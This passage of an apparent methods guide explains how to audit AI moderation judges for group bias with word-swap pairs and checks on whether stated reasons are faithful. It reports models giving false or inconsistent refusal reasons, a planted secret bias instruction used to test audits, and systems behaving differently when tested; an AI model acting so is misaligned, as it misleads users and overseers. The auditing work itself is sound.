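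| Model weights | Compute gradients, keep a fixed copy | Keep a fixed copy, control the randomness, edit the trace |

Public moderation decisions can reveal a suspicious pattern but rarely its cause. If a platform removes 3% of posts that mention Muslims and 1% of those that mention Methodists, other differences between the posts may explain the gap. An auditor who can query the system avoids this problem by submitting two versions of each post that differ only in the group named.

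The levels of access are not strictly ranked. Anyone can download the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, but an auditor can learn little from them about a platform's decisions without that platform's policy prompt. An auditor who queries the same commercial model as the platform, but with a home-made prompt, has the same problem. For a judge, the prompts and logs are probably more useful than the weights. For a classifier, an auditor can run most of the tests by querying the platform's own copy.

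The system's output also limits the audit. *Policy Over Purpose* included WildGuard, a safety model from AllenAI, in its study of reclaimed slurs. WildGuard gives yes-or-no answers without a category, although its developers documented 13 kinds of harm. Llama Guard 3 names a category, but the category was nearly always hate, whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory.

An auditor with access to the prompt can also edit the policy and compare how the verdicts and the reasons change. *Policy Over Purpose* added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use of slurs to a short prompt. The models' rationales filled up with words from the definitions, whichever label they supported. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most distinctive word in rationales for labelling one of the slurs derogatory. Yet the verdicts of two models, Llama 3 and WildChat, became less accurate.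 A reason that uses the policy's wording is therefore weak evidence that the policy determined the verdict.

### Fixing the system and choosing the posts

The auditor starts by recording the model version, prompt, threshold and settings. If the provider could update the model without notice, the auditor also runs about 50 control posts at the start of the audit and again at the end. A change in those verdicts suggests that the system changed during the audit.

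The auditor next chooses which posts to sample. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025), a paper on audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, distinguishes samples drawn before moderation, which show what users upload, from samples drawn after it, which show what other users see. Outside researchers can usually get only the second kind, which leaves out everything the platform has removed. These samples also shrink with age. Research the paper cites found that the share of Twitter posts still available fell by about 2% a month over the first 18 months.

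Removed posts come with a statement of reasons, but an auditor who examines only those posts would miss every post that the system wrongly cleared because of the group the post named.

Randomness could also create a false pattern of bias. Suppose an auditor takes 100 removed posts about Muslims, changes "Muslim" to "Methodist" and compares the new verdicts with the old ones. If the verdicts are somewhat random, a few borderline posts will now pass by chance. No post can go from allowed to removed, because the platform removed all 100 originals. The system will look biased against Muslims even if it treats both groups alike. To avoid this, the auditor should include posts that stayed up and get new verdicts on both versions of every post.

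A simple random sample may contain few violations. At the 2.7% rate that Majumdar and colleagues found on Bluesky, 400 posts would include about 11. Sekwenz and colleagues discuss stratified sampling, in which the auditor divides the posts into groups by, say, language or type of content and samples each group separately. They warn that too many groups leave too few posts in each. For a swap audit, I would divide the posts into clear violations, borderline cases and harmless posts, and sample many borderline cases, where swapping one word is most likely to change the decision.

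A system that gives every post the same verdict will pass any swap test. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed slur in *Policy Over Purpose* and almost every derogatory one, so swapping the group would rarely have changed its verdict on those posts.

The EU's rules for these audits require auditors to justify the size of a sample and how they chose it. The platforms' own risk reports from 2023 that Sekwenz and colleagues examined varied in how much they disclosed about sampling. Snapchat described daily random sampling with a margin of error. YouTube mentioned "statistically significant samples" without giving their size, and Meta mentioned only continuous testing.

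### Building and running the pairs

Suppose the auditor selects 400 posts, half naming Muslims and half naming Methodists, and swaps the group in each. The originals need to include both groups because an edited sentence can sound slightly odd. If every original named Muslims, all the sentences made odd by editing would be about Methodists.

An auditor cannot test some posts fairly by swapping one group for another. "My Muslim neighbours are fasting for Ramadan", for example, makes no sense if "Muslim" becomes "Methodist". Arcuschin and colleagues tested models on hiring, loans and admissions, and used a language model to check for edits that changed more than the intended feature. It rejected 42% of the features they had planned to test, but odd combinations still got through, such as an applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. The auditor should discard bad pairs before seeing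 any verdicts, so that the results cannot influence which pairs they discard.

The auditor then runs each original twice and each edited version once, in random order and in separate conversations. Comparing the two runs of each original shows how often the verdict changes when the text stays the same. The audit takes 1,200 runs, or 20 minutes at one query a second.

### Deciding what counts as naming the group

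Two people should code the reasons without knowing each other's answers. Sekwenz and colleagues recommend this kind of double coding, with a published measure of agreement and a separate expert team to settle disputes.

The coding rule needs care in hate speech cases because a reason can name the group without admitting that the choice of group made any difference. "The post celebrates the killing of Muslims" does this, since the same sentence with "Methodists" would fit the other version equally well. Arcuschin and colleagues do not count a reason that merely repeats a feature of the input, but they do count one that dismisses the feature, for example by calling religion irrelevant. Balasubramanian and colleagues treated dismissals as unfaithful. The same set of reasons can therefore produce two different articulation rates.

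An auditor also has to choose which version's reasons to read. Arcuschin and colleagues accept a mention in the reasoning for either version of a pair. In moderation, the reason for the flagged version matters more because a user would receive it. The example below uses that reason, and counts a mention of the particular group only if the reason presents the group as part of why the judge flagged the post.

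### Reading the result

Here are invented verdicts on the 400 pairs, using the first run of each original.

| | Methodist version flagged | Methodist version cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim version flagged | 150 | 30 |
| Muslim version cleared | 10 | 210 |

The verdict changes in 40 pairs. In 30 of them the judge flags only the Muslim version, and in 10 only the Methodist version. If the group made no difference, the changes should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they are from an even split:

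(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

The judge flags 45% of the Muslim versions and 40% of the Methodist ones, a gap of five percentage points (95% interval about two to eight). A gap this large would occur by chance in only about two of 1,000 audits (p ≈ 0.002).

An auditor who tests many features needs a stricter standard, because some will look important by chance. The usual correction, which Arcuschin and colleagues use, divides the 5% cut-off by the number of features. This result would still pass with 20 features, where the cut-off is 0.0025, but fail with 50, where it is 0.001.

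Of the 40 reasons for the flagged versions, 6 name the group as a reason. The articulation rate is

6 / 40 = 15%

with a 95% interval of about 7% to 29%. The interval is wide because only the changed pairs count. Narrowing it to about five points either side would take around 200 changed verdicts, or 2,000 pairs at the same rate of change.

This is good evidence that the judge treats posts like these more harshly when they name Muslims, and that it usually leaves this out of its reasons. Some of the other 34 reasons may be incomplete rather than false. To separate the two, the auditor can replace the stated cause in each of the 34 flagged posts and run the posts through the judge again. If the judge still flags 20 of them, those 20 reasons are probably false and the other 14 were only incomplete.

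The five-point gap also applies only to this sample. The auditor chose many borderline posts, so the gap across the whole platform is probably smaller. Leaving an influence out of the stated reasons isn't necessarily concealment, since the model may be unable to detect what influenced its decision.

The 360 unchanged pairs can serve as a baseline, though Arcuschin and colleagues exclude such pairs when they measure how often a reason names a feature, because the pairs provide no evidence that the feature had an effect. If the judge also names the group as a reason in 15% of the 150 pairs where it flagged both versions, the six mentions probably reflect a habit of wording. If it almost never does so in those pairs, the six look more like real reports of a cause.

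### When identical runs disagree

Suppose 12 of the 400 originals get a different verdict on their second run. About 12 of the 40 changes after a swap could then be due to chance. If none of the reasons in those 12 cases names the group, the articulation rate among the rest is 6 out of 28, or 21%. The auditor can't tell which 12 to exclude, so 21% is only a rough estimate.

Swap results are harder to interpret when more of the judge's verdicts change at random. If 80 of the posts are borderline, the judge might flag their Muslim versions 60% of the time and their Methodist versions 35% of the time. Swapping the group would then change about 42 verdicts, only slightly more than the 37 or so that would differ between two identical runs. But about 31 of the 42 posts would be flagged only in the Muslim version, and about 11 only in the Methodist version. Random changes alone would split about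 evenly between the two, so McNemar's test can still detect the bias.

In that situation, the articulation rate means much less. If a verdict often changes between runs on the same text, the difference between the two versions may not have caused the change, and the stated reason may have omitted nothing. For each pair whose verdicts differ, the auditor can run both versions another 20 times and read the reasons only if the flagging rates clearly differ.

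Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, an audit of chatbot refusals. Their system, AI Watchman, regularly asked models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social topics and recorded which pages they refused. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. The models were refusing to produce text, not judging users' posts, but in both cases an auditor has to ask whether the stated reason is the real one.

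When refusals about abortion rose in September 2025, the researchers ran four pages through GPT-4.1 another 100 times each.

| Page | Earlier result | Explicit refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker | Not refused | 0 |

The third page had counted as acceptable, yet the model refused it three times out of four. A single run can easily misclassify a borderline page. Dai and colleagues conclude that abortion refusals probably did increase, though they had no comparable set of 100 runs from before the rise.

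They also report that GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60% in two weeks. The method collected about ten pages per topic, so only four pages may have changed. By chance alone, four changes would all go in the same direction about one time in eight. The rise justifies a closer look, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had changed its policy.

### Reasons that other cases contradict

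Auditors can sometimes test a stated reason without making any swaps, by looking for similar cases where the reason applied just as strongly but the model decided differently. GPT-4.1 gave length as the reason for 69.8% of its refusals. One page it refused for this reason, about the persecution of Uyghurs in China, was longer than 97% of the pages in the dataset. But Dai and colleagues found that the model had repeated even longer pages on more than 380 occasions. Length may have contributed to the refusal, but it can't be the whole explanation.

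They also took pages the model had refused as too long, shortened them to about 19,000 characters, and tried again. Some requests then succeeded, which supports the stated reason in those cases. The model refused others again and still gave length as the reason.

The models sometimes cited copyright as a reason for refusing, although Wikipedia's licences allow people to reproduce its text. This error does not prove that the stated reason was unfaithful, because a mistaken belief about copyright could still have caused the refusal. In other refusals, the stated reason was that the page covered events after the models' training data ended, yet the models repeated other pages about recent events. That inconsistency is better evidence that something else was involved.

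This method suits auditors with little access. With enough statements of reasons and the posts themselves, they could check whether a platform that removed one post for "violent language" left up others with stronger language.

### Five commercial tools, tested from outside

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an auditor can learn from queries alone. The researchers sent over five million queries to moderation tools from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft and to two from Google, including Perspective. The tools returned scores without reasons, so the researchers had to work out what caused the scores themselves.

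Their swap test used 34 pairs of terms, each matching a marginalised group with a dominant one. They applied the pairs to 25,738 sentences built from templates and 9,190 based on real posts, and calculated

difference = f(sentence with dominant group) − f(sentence with marginalised group)

where f is the hate score. A negative number means that naming the marginalised group raised the score. The average was −0.24 for "gay" but only −0.05 for "LGBTQ+", so an auditor who tried just one term for the group could have missed most of the effect. Terms for Latino people often lowered the score.

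The differences were generally larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones. A hateful sentence may already score close to the maximum, so naming a group can't raise its score much. Amazon's tool scored harmless sentences higher when they named Muslims or Jews, but this effect disappeared in hateful sentences, so an audit that used only clear violations would have missed it.

Hartmann and colleagues then computed SHAP attributions for sentences that the tools had misjudged. This took more than a million queries and, for two of the tools, two weeks of continuous requests. Two researchers used the attributions to sort 928 false flags and 1,086 misses by likely cause. Neutral sentences that named a group made up 27% of the false flags they examined from Microsoft's tool, but 6% of those from Perspective.

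These causes are partly the researchers' interpretation. When they coded the same sentences separately, their agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They say they could not fully analyse why the tools failed without access to weights or gradients, and they ask companies and regulators to give researchers that access.

### When the group should matter

A swap audit can mistake a sensible distinction for bias. Many people would allow a Black author to use a reclaimed slur that they would object to from a white author. Davidson (2024), in *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, studied such cases with *conjoint analysis*, a method from survey research. The researcher varies several features of a case at once, such as the author's race and the wording, and estimates the average effect of each:

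effect of a feature = average flagging rate with it − average flagging rate without it

If the other features vary at random, they balance out. The method can also show whether one feature matters only in combination with another, which a single swap cannot.

Davidson found that GPT-4o responded to context much as human annotators did. It took the author's race into account when deciding whether racist language or a reclaimed slur broke the policy. Prompting could make it more sensitive to context, though some demographic bias remained. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance which differences in treatment the policy permits. If the policy permits this use of race, a reason that mentions the author's race would be faithful and acceptable, and a high articulation rate would be desirable.

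*AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks* (Davidson, 2025) compared people with three leading models on pairs of posts. The models reasoned for longer on the cases that took people longer to decide. Effort also rose for both people and models when the two posts did not differ in the features that mattered most. An auditor might use the length of a model's reasoning to find borderline posts, because a provider that hides the reasoning trace may still disclose how many tokens the model used.

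### What can go wrong

Unannounced model updates can spoil an audit while it is running. Each round of AI Watchman's chatbot queries takes about ten days, long enough for a model to change partway through. Running the two versions of each pair close together reduces this problem, since an update will then usually affect both. Hartmann and colleagues repeated their main experiments about two months later and got consistent results, but several of the companies did not disclose which version of their model was running. An audit result therefore needs a date and applies only until the model or the prompt changes.

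Artificial test posts are easier to control than real ones, but less representative. To compare moderation systems, Fasching and Lelkes built 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups, as the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* describes. Nobody could collect matched real posts on that scale. But when Hartmann and colleagues swapped group names, the effect of a name varied more in sentences from real posts than in templates, because it interacted with the rest of the text. An average from templates may therefore hide the cases that matter most to users. A sensible compromise is to use templates to find problems and then confirm them on edited real posts.

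Large audits also need software to read the reasons, and language models make mistakes when they do this. Arcuschin and colleagues compared eight models with two people on 100 samples. The best were right 90% of the time. The cheaper model they actually used was right 84% of the time and tended to see mentions that people did not, which makes explanations look more complete than they are. If people check a sample, the auditor can correct for this:

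true rate = (observed rate − f) / (h − f)

Here h is the share of real mentions that the model catches, and f is the share of other reasons that it wrongly counts as mentions. With h at 90% and f at 10%, an observed articulation rate of 22% is corrected to 15%. If there are only 40 reasons, people should read them all.

An auditor can also test the audit itself by planting a known bias. Arcuschin and colleagues gave a model 40 different versions of a secret instruction to favour or penalise certain features without saying so. Their software detected 34 and missed the other six because the model that read the explanations mistook ordinary financial terms for mentions of the planted feature. A moderation auditor with access to the prompt could add a hidden instruction to be stricter about Methodists and check whether the audit finds it.

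The hardest problem is that a system may behave differently when it is being tested. A company could easily recognise an account that sends hundreds of nearly identical sentences about religion and route its queries to a more careful model. A language model might also respond differently to a post that looks like part of an experiment. An auditor can reduce both risks by mixing the test pairs with ordinary posts and spreading them over several accounts.

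An auditor with access to the logs can do a better check by rerunning the posts from several hundred past decisions through the system under test and comparing the new verdicts with the recorded ones. If repeated runs on the same posts disagree with each other 3% of the time, but the new verdicts differ from the recorded ones 15% of the time, the auditor is probably not testing the system that made those decisions.
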